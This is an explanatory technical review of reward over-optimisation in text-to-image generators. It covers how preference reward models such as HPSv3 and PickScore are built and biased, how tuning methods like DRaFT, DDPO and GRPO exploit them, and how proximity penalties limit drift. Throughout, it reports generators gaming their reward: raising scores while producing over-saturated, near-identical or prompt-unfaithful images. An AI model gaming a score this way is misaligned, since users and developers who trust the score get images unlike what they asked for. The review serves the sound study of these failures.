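# Over-optimising text-to-image generators against learned preference rewards, and penalties that keep images close to the prompt

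## Image generators, reward models and over-optimisation

A text-to-image generator, such as those in the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, is a model that turns a written prompt and a set of random numbers into a picture. Developers first train a generator on a large collection of captioned images. Many then tune it further, or steer it while it runs, so that its pictures score higher on a second model that predicts which images people will like. This usually helps at first, but if the tuning goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the pictures turn garish, start to resemble one another or stop showing what the user asked for. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. A common defence is a proximity penalty, which lowers the score as the system moves away from where it started.

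### From noise to image

The dominant image generators are diffusion models and the closely related flow models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion as two opposite processes. One adds random noise to a real image until only noise is left. The other, which a neural network learns, turns noise back into an image. During training, the network receives an image x₀ mixed with noise ε in a known proportion, xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it, typically for ten to fifty steps. The broad layout forms before the fine detail.

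A flow model also turns noise into an image, and its network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should move. In the common straight-line version, the noisy image at time t is zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where x₀ is the finished image and ε is the noise. Subtracting t times the predicted velocity from zₜ therefore gives an estimate of the finished image at any time t.

A text encoder, a separate network, converts the prompt into numbers called a prompt embedding, which the generator uses at every step. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) writes the process as G_θ(ε, p) = x₀, where θ is the generator's weights, ε the starting noise, p the prompt and x₀ the resulting image. Some samplers also add fresh noise along the way. The weights, the starting noise and the prompt can each be changed to seek a higher score.

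Most systems also use classifier-free guidance, usually just called guidance. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

With w = 1 this is the ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values push the image harder towards the prompt, but Lim and Gandelsman (2026), in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, note that they also reduce variety and can over-saturate the colours. Over-saturated colour therefore doesn't prove over-optimisation by itself, and comparisons between generators mean little unless the sampling settings match. For example, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, report that the same unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 22.35 on PickScore, a widely used reward model, under one set of sampling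 settings and 20.58 under another.

### A score in place of a human judge

Tuning a generator requires a rating for every image it produces during training. The short training runs in *MEND* used 48 prompts with 24 images each, repeated for 100 updates, for a total of 115,200 images, which is too many for a panel of people to rate during training.

A reward model takes the place of a panel of human judges. Developers show people two images for the same prompt, record which one they pick, and train a network to score images so that the chosen ones tend to score higher. The usual way to relate scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that image A beats image B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, each image has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to about 73 per cent.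 *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on around 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. Its developers say that it captures visual quality, composition and aesthetics but does not explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt, and they add separate scores for that.

Lim and Gandelsman give an example of a reward model favouring an image that departs from the prompt. The prompt asks for a White House hallway in the style of a 1960s documentary, on grainy black-and-white film, with a military aide waiting in silhouette. HPSv3, a reward model trained on 1.17 million human comparisons, scored a colour image 10.953 and a black-and-white image 9.276, although anyone who had asked for a black-and-white photograph would have ranked the second image higher.

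The example is extremely simple, but it is not an isolated case. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote prompts asking for unfashionable qualities such as poor lighting or clashing colours, and paired an image that fitted each prompt with a conventionally attractive one that did not. HPSv3 scored the fitting image higher in only 38 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance. CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text and was not trained on human preferences, did so in 91 per cent. The information needed to tell the images apart was therefore available, but HPSv3 had been trained on what people like in general, and these prompts called for something particular.

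### Proxy, true goal and the curve between them

The score is a proxy for what the user wants from the image, which no one can write down as a formula. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes what happens when people optimise a proxy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, two problems that are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves at its task even on new examples, but the task is to earn a high score, which doesn't fully match what people want.

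In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of the effect, using language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised against those proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

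They also found that simple formulas fit the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another). For best-of-n sampling, which means producing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, followed a similar formula with βd replaced by β log d.

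Image generators show the same pattern, though less neatly. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator's HPSv2 score kept rising throughout training, but its pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tracks a held-out score, which is not used in training and serves only as a check. This score rose with the trained one at first, then stalled or fell.

The fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that is always too high by the same constant. This proxy ranks every output correctly, so optimising against it does no harm, however far it goes. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour something the generator can readily produce more of. In the hallway case they do, since any generator can make a picture more colourful.

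Collecting more human comparisons delays over-optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed during optimisation. Increasing the divergence beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks a decline. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 5,000 comparisons to 5 million raises the limit by only about a third. Their theory assumes idealised, normally distributed rewards and their experiments used language models, so the exact figure should not be applied to images. The slow growth is still a reason to look for protections other than more comparisons.

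### Three kinds of damage

A single curve labelled "quality" hides the fact that an image can go wrong in quite different ways.

Tuning an image generator for reward can make its images look worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found over-saturated colours, bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs in the output of generators they had tuned this way. The images can also become alike, so that a user who asks for twenty versions gets twenty nearly identical pictures. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) treats this as the natural end point of reward tuning, because a generator maximises its average score by producing only the top-scoring picture.

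The image can also drift from the prompt, by leaving out specified content or adding unrequested content. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator tuned on HPSv3 added an unrequested person, and the image still scored highly.

In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), generators rewarded for rendering written words correctly filled more and more of each picture with lettering, until the images lost their variety, scenery and any link to the rest of the prompt. Such failures also occur separately. When Hong and colleagues used an object detector as the reward, the images kept the requested objects but lost realism and variety. When they used the human-preference score HPS, aesthetic scores rose but the arrangement of objects got worse.

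The distinction affects what a test can find. Tests of realism and variety would pass a hundred colour photographs of the hallway if they all looked good and differed from one another. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates "semantic collapse" from "diversity collapse", but it tests for the first with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, which are themselves preference models. If such a model also scores colour images higher, it will miss the error.

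### Paying for distance

A proximity penalty changes the target of the optimisation to

objective = reward − weight × distance

where distance means how far the optimised thing has moved from its starting point. The weight sets the exchange rate. Lai and colleagues describe both ends: with a small weight the reward dominates, variety shrinks and reward hacking becomes more likely, while a large weight keeps the model close to its old self and limits what it can gain.

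The colour image of the hallway scores 1.677 points higher than the black-and-white one. The penalty reverses that order only if the colour image's extra distance from the starting point, multiplied by the penalty's weight, is more than 1.677. If the original generator would have drawn the scene in colour about as readily, there is no extra distance, and no weight will reverse the order.

Everything then depends on where the distance starts and what it measures. There are four main choices.

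| What moves | Starting point | What the distance compares |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | The reference model, a frozen copy from before the tuning | How likely each model is to produce the same images |
| The starting noise | The bell-curve distribution that normally supplies it | How unusual the noise has become |
| The prompt embedding | The embedding of the user's own words | Two lists of numbers |
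| The rewritten prompt | The user's own words | Two texts, by wording or by meaning |

The most familiar penalty is the one on the generator, usually a KL divergence. Its benefit is contested. Gao and colleagues found that in their language-model experiments the penalty did no more than stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

None of these distances directly measures whether the picture shows what the user asked for. An image's closeness to the old model's output and its closeness to the prompt's meaning can change independently. Saini and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, both tuned on PickScore by different methods. The two versions' images had moved the same distance, 0.313, from the original model's images for the same prompt and noise. CLIP similarity, a rough gauge of how well an image matches its prompt,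 went from 0.283 in the original to 0.280 in one version and 0.291 in the other. Some of the changes in the second version were clearly improvements, since it drew objects and counts that the original had left out or got wrong. A strict penalty would have discouraged those corrections along with any other change.

Lim and Gandelsman, by contrast, kept the generator, FLUX, frozen and trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts for a higher HPSv3 score. The resulting images won 67.5 per cent of comparisons with images from the original prompts when scored by HPSv3, but 12.5 per cent when Google's Gemini judged both looks and fidelity to the request. The rewritten prompts had dropped small but important details. A penalty on changes to the generator's weights would have been zero, because the weights had not changed.

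## What the reward models measure and what they miss

The reward models in common use start from a network that already relates images to text, and most are then trained further on human judgements of images. They differ in their inputs, in who made the judgements and in what instructions those people followed. These differences explain much of what each score gets wrong.

### CLIP similarity

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained both to match images with their captions, using a huge collection from the internet. After training, an image and a fitting caption have vectors that point in similar directions. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

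This training doesn't use judgements of which images people like. It also requires little precision, because the main subject is often enough to identify the right caption, regardless of how many objects there are or where they are. Several reward models start from a large version of CLIP called ViT-H/14. It accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels and texts of up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). An object 40 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image therefore shrinks to about 9 pixels, and anything in the prompt after the 77th token has no effect on the score.

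CLIP is a weak predictor of human preference. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) let users of a web application write prompts and choose between two images. CLIP scored 60.8 per cent at predicting their choices, while random guessing scored 56.8 per cent under the same scoring rule.

### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector and outputs a rating. It was trained on scores that people gave to single images, both photographs and generated ones. Stable Diffusion's developers used the predictor to clean their training data, so generators in that family tend to produce images it rates highly even before any reward tuning.

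The score depends only on how the picture looks, not on the prompt, so leaving out half of what the user asked for is not penalised in itself. The same picture also scores highest for every prompt, and nothing in the score discourages a generator from producing it every time.

This also rules out some repairs. The method in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) works mainly through the text given to the reward model. Aesthetic Predictor 2.5, a later model, takes only images, so the researchers had to compare clean images with slightly noisy copies instead.

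### How a network learns from choices

The other reward models learn from comparisons. For each pair of images, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here r_w is the score of the image the person chose, and r_l is the score of the other image. The term inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice.

If the network scores the chosen image 1.2 and the rejected image 0.2, the predicted probability that the chosen image is preferred is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27 per cent, the loss would be 1.31, and the correction to the network would be almost three times as strong. Once the chosen image leads by three points, the loss is only 0.05 and training on the pair changes the network very little.

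The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to the score of every image for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so this kind of training does not make scores for different prompts comparable.

The person's reason for choosing an image also isn't recorded. A network's score might be the sum of one part for looks and another for matching the prompt. An attractive but unfaithful image might get 2.0 for looks and −0.5 for the match, while a plainer, faithful one gets 0.5 for each. The attractive image leads by 1.5 to 1.0, and the network predicts that 62 per cent of people would choose it. If people choose such images, training increases the weight on looks. A generator tuned on the sum can then raise its score by matching the prompt less closely, as long as it gains more in looks than it loses in the match.

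### ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from BLIP, another network trained on images and captions. CLIP processes the image and text separately and compares them only at the end, using cosine similarity. ImageReward combines them earlier through cross-attention, which relates parts of the text to parts of the image, and a small network turns the result into a score. Hired annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked between four and nine images per prompt. This produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts.

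ImageReward predicted 65.1 per cent of choices in a test set, almost matching the 65.3 per cent rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

PickScore is a CLIP ViT-H/14 model fine-tuned on 583,747 choices made by users of the Pick-a-Pic application. When users declared a tie, the training target was an even split. The users had written the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted, whereas a hired annotator would have to guess. Even so, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often ranked more attractive images above those that CLIP favoured, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

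The users also tended to prefer images made with a guidance strength of 9 to those made with 3. PickScore may therefore have learned to favour some of the over-saturation that strong guidance causes. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) got over-saturated images when they used PickScore to select the best image over several rounds of refinement.

HPSv2 starts from the same version of CLIP as PickScore and uses essentially the same loss. Its reported score is the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings, sometimes multiplied by 100, so 0.277 and 27.7 are the same result. Scores fall in a narrow range. In the original benchmark, the weakest generator averaged about 23 and the strongest about 28.

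The important differences are in the data. Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices from 57 contractors, who had written instructions for cases where looks and prompt-following conflict. If one image was clearly more attractive and realistic, or the other was badly distorted, they were to choose the better-looking image, even if the other matched the prompt better. They were to choose by prompt match only when the images looked about equally good. In one worked example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", annotators were to rank a clean image of a cat with elf ears above a blurry, malformed alternative.

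That rule makes sense for the cat, since few people want a malformed picture. But it can also lead HPSv2 to score an attractive image above one that matches the prompt better, and tuning a generator on HPSv2 will apply that preference thousands of times.

Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite user-written prompts to remove modifiers such as resolution, sharpness, light and image quality, because they found many of these words contradictory or specific to certain generators. A request for the goddess Isis as a "renaissance oil painting" became a plain sentence about a regal Isis. The rewriting made the annotators' work easier, but it left HPSv2 with few examples in which a prompt asked for dim light or a blurred image and annotators preferred the image that complied.

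### HPSv3 and HPSv3++

HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a language model that also accepts images. Ma and colleagues trained it on comparisons among images from 16 generators and real photographs. The larger network accounts for most of the improvement. On the project's own test set, a CLIP version reached 63.5 per cent accuracy and the Qwen version reached 76.9 per cent.

They also changed the loss so that each score is a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. The predicted probability that one image is preferred to another is then an average over both curves. If one image leads by one point and both scores have a standard deviation of 1, this probability falls from 73 per cent to about 68 per cent. The network can therefore make less confident predictions when the choice is close, and the change raised accuracy on the same test by 0.6 percentage points.

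Each label in HPSv3's training data still combines aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, because annotators considered all three but recorded only one winner. An older aesthetic predictor also shaped the data, since the real photographs used as the upper end of the quality range were those it scored in the top tenth of each category.

*HPSv3++* (2026) replaces the combined label with two separate ones. Annotators compared pairs of images made by Qwen-Image, a recent generator, which produced six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. They chose which image followed the text better and, separately, which looked better. Filtering left about 95,000 text-following pairs and 117,000 aesthetic pairs. HPSv3++ uses the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and was 88.1 per cent accurate on the text-following test, compared with 73.3 per cent for HPSv3.

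The developers discarded a human label if both HPSv3 and a second automatic judge disagreed with it, which removed roughly a third of the pairs. They filtered the test pairs the same way, so this result probably comes from easier cases than raw human choices would provide. HPSv3++ also still outputs a single number. The separate questions give the network better information about fidelity, but good looks can still offset poor fidelity in the score.

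### When looks outweigh the request

The error can be large, as in Lim and Gandelsman's black-and-white hallway example. HPSv3 scores the colour image higher by a margin that, under the basic Bradley–Terry formula, corresponds to a prediction that 84 per cent of people would choose it.

Guo and colleagues also tested the other reward models on their prompts for unfashionable qualities. They used a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with human ones, to label which image in each pair fitted the prompt. PickScore ranked the fitting image higher in 85 per cent of pairs, ImageReward in 76 per cent and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, in 57 per cent. BLIP, which had no preference training, did so in 97 per cent. ImageReward starts from BLIP, so its lower score suggests that preference training made it worse at this task.

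The same researchers made portraits of happy people, then edited them to change only the expression, as far as possible. When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for ImageReward and 96 per cent for BLIP.

A third test used 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects. For each photograph, a generator made a clean image of the same content from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored both images against a prompt that included the effect. The clean image scored 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the effect was the look of degraded film. These gaps are large, since most HPSv3 scores lie between 0 and 15.

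Guo and colleagues also report that about 10,000 real paintings scored 5.86 on average, lower than images from most modern generators. This is weaker evidence because it compares scores across different prompts, and training on pairs does not put those scores on a common scale.

The way HPSv3's developers chose their annotators and labels probably explains part of this. Annotators had to agree with a panel of artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs, and apart from choices collected from Midjourney users, training used only pairs with very high annotator agreement. Guo and colleagues argue that this discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. A defender of HPSv3 could reply that its developers intended it to predict what most people like, and that it does so.

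Other studies find similar biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with bright light, busy detail and vivid colour. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that preference-trained models score attractive faces higher whatever the caption, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports biases by race and gender. ImageReward showed less of the attractiveness bias, possibly because its instructions to annotators emphasised personal taste the least.

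### The scoring paradox

Reward models can also err in the opposite direction, by giving an image a lower score because it contains more than the prompt mentions. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to add detail to short prompts, then generated images from both versions. The images from the detailed prompts were more elaborate, and the LAION predictor rated them higher (6.780 against 6.555), but they scored lower on CLIP similarity (0.326 against 0.340) and ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955). Ba and colleagues call this a scoring paradox because they think the better images get the lower scores.

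They explain it by dividing the information in an image into the part it shares with the text and the part it adds. CLIP similarity then behaves roughly like

shared information / √(information in text × information in image)

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information. A plain image contains 3 of them and 6 others, 9 in total, so its score is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. A richer image contains 3.2 of them and 12.8 others, 16 in total, so its score is 3.2/√(4 × 16) = 0.4. The richer image shows more of what the text describes but scores lower because the added detail increases the denominator faster than the numerator.

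The formula is an analogy, since CLIP computes a cosine between learned vectors and doesn't measure information. The premise is also open to doubt, because Ba and colleagues ranked the images from enriched prompts highest by design, without asking people to compare them with the plainer ones. If someone who typed a short prompt didn't want the additions, as may be the case, a lower score for matching the prompt is correct.

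The drop in score from added detail is also much smaller for some models than for others. HPSv2 fell only from 0.277 to 0.276. PickScore fell by 0.022, which corresponds to a preference of about 50.5% to 49.5% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The evidence for a real penalty on added detail is therefore strongest for CLIP and models based on BLIP.

CLIP similarity alone is an ambiguous check on fidelity. A lower value can mean that the image has lost something the user asked for, or that it contains everything requested plus a detailed background.

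### Images unlike the training data

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts human choices between ordinary generated images. The table gives this accuracy on the HPSv2 test set and on the HPSv3 test set, which includes better photographs and images from newer generators. The last row comes from *HPSv3++* and the other figures come from Ma and colleagues.

| Reward model | Starting network | Human data | HPSv2 test set | HPSv3 test set |
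|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | CLIP ViT-H/14 | None beyond web captions | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| LAION predictor | CLIP image vector | Ratings of single images | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 choices | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million comparisons | 85.4% | 76.9% |
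| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | HPSv3's data plus 212,000 pairs | Not reported | 86.7% |

The LAION predictor has no access to the prompt, yet it predicted 76.8 per cent of choices on the first set, close to the 78.1 per cent rate at which two human annotators agreed. A model can therefore score well on such a test while learning very little about fidelity to the prompt. The annotators may still have considered the prompts, because the set mixes strong and weak generators, and strong ones tend to make images that are both prettier and more faithful. On Pick-a-Pic, the same predictor did no better than chance.

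Accuracy also drops sharply on the newer images. HPSv2 loses 18 points between the two columns, although both contain ordinary output from generators that nobody had tuned against it. Heavy optimisation moves images further from the training data, towards those whose scores are too high. The pairwise loss does not directly limit the scores of images unlike any in the training pairs.

CLIP is the clearest example of a model that can choose well between two ordinary images without being a safe training target. It did very well at choosing between finished images in Guo and colleagues' study. But when Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo directly on CLIP similarity, training collapsed. The generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours, counts and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. The same procedure with ImageReward left it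 at 0.70. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, and a different training set-up might have avoided the collapse.

A reward model can also lose its ability to tell images apart during tuning. *HPSv3++* found that, as a generator was tuned, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores among images for the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The paper interprets this as a sign that HPSv3 was becoming less sensitive to differences in quality. But the images were also becoming more alike, so even a perfect judge would have given them more similar scores.

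HPSv3++ also takes as input an estimate of the generator's ability and the stage of tuning. Part of its training uses unlabelled images, with an objective that directly encourages a wider spread of scores. As expected, its spread grew from 1.23 to 2.67 during tuning. A wider spread gives the optimiser a stronger signal, but it helps users only if the highest-scoring images are the ones they would have chosen.

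## How a generator is pushed toward a higher score

A reward model only scores images, so raising the score takes a separate procedure that either changes the generator or selects among its images. The main procedures differ in how much information they get from each scored image, which affects how quickly they find the reward model's errors.

### Gradients through the sampling steps

HPSv2, ImageReward and similar models are neural networks, so a computer can calculate the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would change their scores. The chain rule extends this calculation back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights, and an optimiser then adjusts each weight in the direction that raises the score.

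The main obstacle is memory, because the calculation needs the intermediate results of every sampling step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimated that 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about a terabyte for a single image. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by recomputing most intermediate results when needed and by training only about 800,000 added weights, known as LoRA, instead of 800 million.

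ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, avoids most of this overhead. It runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step, estimates the finished image from there in a single prediction, scores the estimate and passes the gradient back through that prediction alone.

DRaFT scores the finished image instead. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) found that passing the gradient back through only the last few steps worked better than passing it through all 50. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.270 on HPSv2 before tuning, 0.303 after tuning through all 50 steps and 0.347 after tuning through the last step alone. They think the long path did worse because gradients grow out of control as they pass back through many steps. A variant called DRaFT-LV reached 0.354. It adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises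 it again and combines the gradients from several such copies, which gives a steadier estimate of the gradient.

Training through the last step alone still changes the whole image, because the generator uses the same weights at every step.

Prabhudesai and colleagues got worse results with the full path. Within two epochs (passes through the training prompts), their generator was producing the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, therefore picks a random number of steps, from 0 to 50, for each update.

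### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it can use rewards that have no usable gradient, such as a count of the objects in an image. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that, for these rewards, gradient methods need a differentiable substitute, which developers must collect data for and train.

DDPO, the method in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), treats each denoising step as an action. The generator starts from the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is to produce the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler adds a little random noise at each step, so several next images are possible and each has a probability that the computer can calculate. Only the finished image gets a score. The weights then move in the direction

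average of [ r(x₀, p) × Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, p) ]

where r is the score, p the prompt, π the probability of each step and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights. In practice, developers subtract an average score from r. Steps that led to an above-average image become more likely, and steps that led to a below-average one become less likely.

The signal is noisy because every step receives the same score, so an early step that produces a good layout gets the same credit as a late step that produces bad texture. When Clark and colleagues tuned for the LAION aesthetic score, their gradient method was more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

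DPOK, from the same year, used a similar method with a KL penalty. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that DPOK trained each model on only one prompt, and that DDPO used a simple set of 45 animals and three activities. They extended the approach to 1.5 million prompts.

Flow models need an extra change because their usual sampler is deterministic. Once the starting noise is fixed, each step has only one possible result, so reinforcement learning has no alternatives to compare. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this sampler with one that adds noise at every step and corrects the velocity so that the distribution of noisy images at each time stays the same. DanceGRPO makes the same kind of conversion, according to *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025).

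Liu and colleagues saved time by generating training images in 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which they kept for final images. They used GenEval's object checks as the reward and a KL term to limit drift, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on that benchmark rose from 63 to 95 per cent.

These methods also limit the size of each update. They divide a step's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and stop rewarding further change once this ratio moves a set distance from 1. The generator can still change a lot over thousands of small updates.

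### Scoring an image against its group

The "GR" in GRPO stands for "group relative". The generator makes several images for the same prompt, and each image's training signal, called its advantage, depends on how it compares with the others:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

This removes differences in typical score between prompts. Scores might be around 12 for an easy prompt and around 4 for a hard one, but for both prompts the better images get positive advantages and the worse ones get negative advantages.

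The table shows two made-up groups of four images with scores on HPSv3's scale. Both groups have a mean of 10, but the standard deviation is 1.87 in the first and 0.0187 in the second.

| Image | Score, clear differences | Score, trivial differences | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9.98 | −1.07 |
| B | 9 | 9.99 | −0.53 |
| C | 10 | 10.00 | 0 |
| D | 13 | 10.03 | +1.60 |

Under the basic Bradley–Terry formula, the scores in the first group imply that 99 per cent of people would choose D over A, compared with 51 per cent in the second group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the generator gets an equally strong push towards D in both cases.

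That does harm when the reward model ranks near-identical images wrongly, and a slight bias towards, say, brighter colours is most likely to decide the order when images are this similar. The problem can also grow during training. The narrowing of HPSv3's scores that *HPSv3++* measured would raise the advantage of an image one point above the group mean from 0.93 to 1.22.

Zhang and colleagues had too many prompts to keep statistics for each, so they instead divided by the standard deviation across a whole batch of different prompts. When the images in a group have nearly equal scores, their advantages are then nearly equal too. But every image for an easy prompt can get a positive advantage, including the worst one. *Pref-GRPO* keeps the groups but replaces the scores with pairwise comparisons.

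### Fitting re-noised images

Forward-process methods do not need a record of how the generator produced each image. They take the finished image, score it, mix it with fresh noise and train the generator on the result, much as in its original training. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, write the basic loss as

loss = (a/2) × ‖v − u‖²

where a is the image's advantage, v is the velocity the generator predicts and u is the velocity that would lead back to the scored image. If a is positive, training pulls v towards u, and the pull fades as v gets closer. If a is negative, training pushes v away from u, and the push gets stronger as the distance grows.

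Suppose v and u are single numbers, with v = 1 and u = 0, and each update moves v by a tenth of the pull or push. With a = 1, v falls to about 0.12 after 20 updates and is settling at the target. With a = −1, v rises to about 6.7 and is accelerating. Nothing stops this movement, because a bad image gives the update something to move away from but no target to move toward.

DiffusionNFT prevents this by using a second copy of the generator that changes more slowly. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, its loss has a stable target at

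v_copy + (a/β)(u − v_copy)

where v_copy is the copy's prediction and β is a positive setting. With β = 1, v_copy = 1 and u = 0, an advantage of −0.5 gives a target of 1.5. The generator moves away from the bad image and then stops. However, an advantage of +0.5 gives a target of 0.5, only halfway to the good image. Cao and colleagues argue that this distorts what the generator learns from good images, and their own method changes the loss only for bad ones.

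The copy also has to change with the generator, so the targets change during training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that forward-process methods tend to converge faster than Flow-GRPO and related methods. They warn that if the copy follows the generator too closely, the two can drift jointly and exploit flaws in the reward.

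### Keeping the best of N

Best-of-N selection raises the score without changing the generator's weights. The generator makes N images for a prompt from different starting noise, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Clark and colleagues used N = 16 as a baseline. At that setting, the user waits for 16 images to be generated on every request.

Selection can still favour the reward model's errors, but only those that appear in images the generator already makes. Suppose one image in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates. The chance of including such an image is 1.6 per cent in a batch of 16 and 63 per cent in a batch of 1,000.

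The distance from the original generator also grows slowly with N. If no two images get exactly the same score, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, the formula that Gao and colleagues used in their language-model experiments. The divergence is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

### Which route finds the errors fastest

Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward by several methods. Every run converged except RAFT's, which became unstable as training went on. They then had people compare the images, and to explain the results they suggested that gradient methods exploit a reward model's errors more readily because they can follow its gradients directly.

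| Method | Uses reward gradients | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

DRaFT and reinforcement learning make the most informative comparison because they reached similar ImageReward scores. But people ranked DRaFT's images lower, and the images' aesthetic score, which was not used in training, fell below the untuned generator's. ReFL is harder to judge because it raised the score used in training much further.

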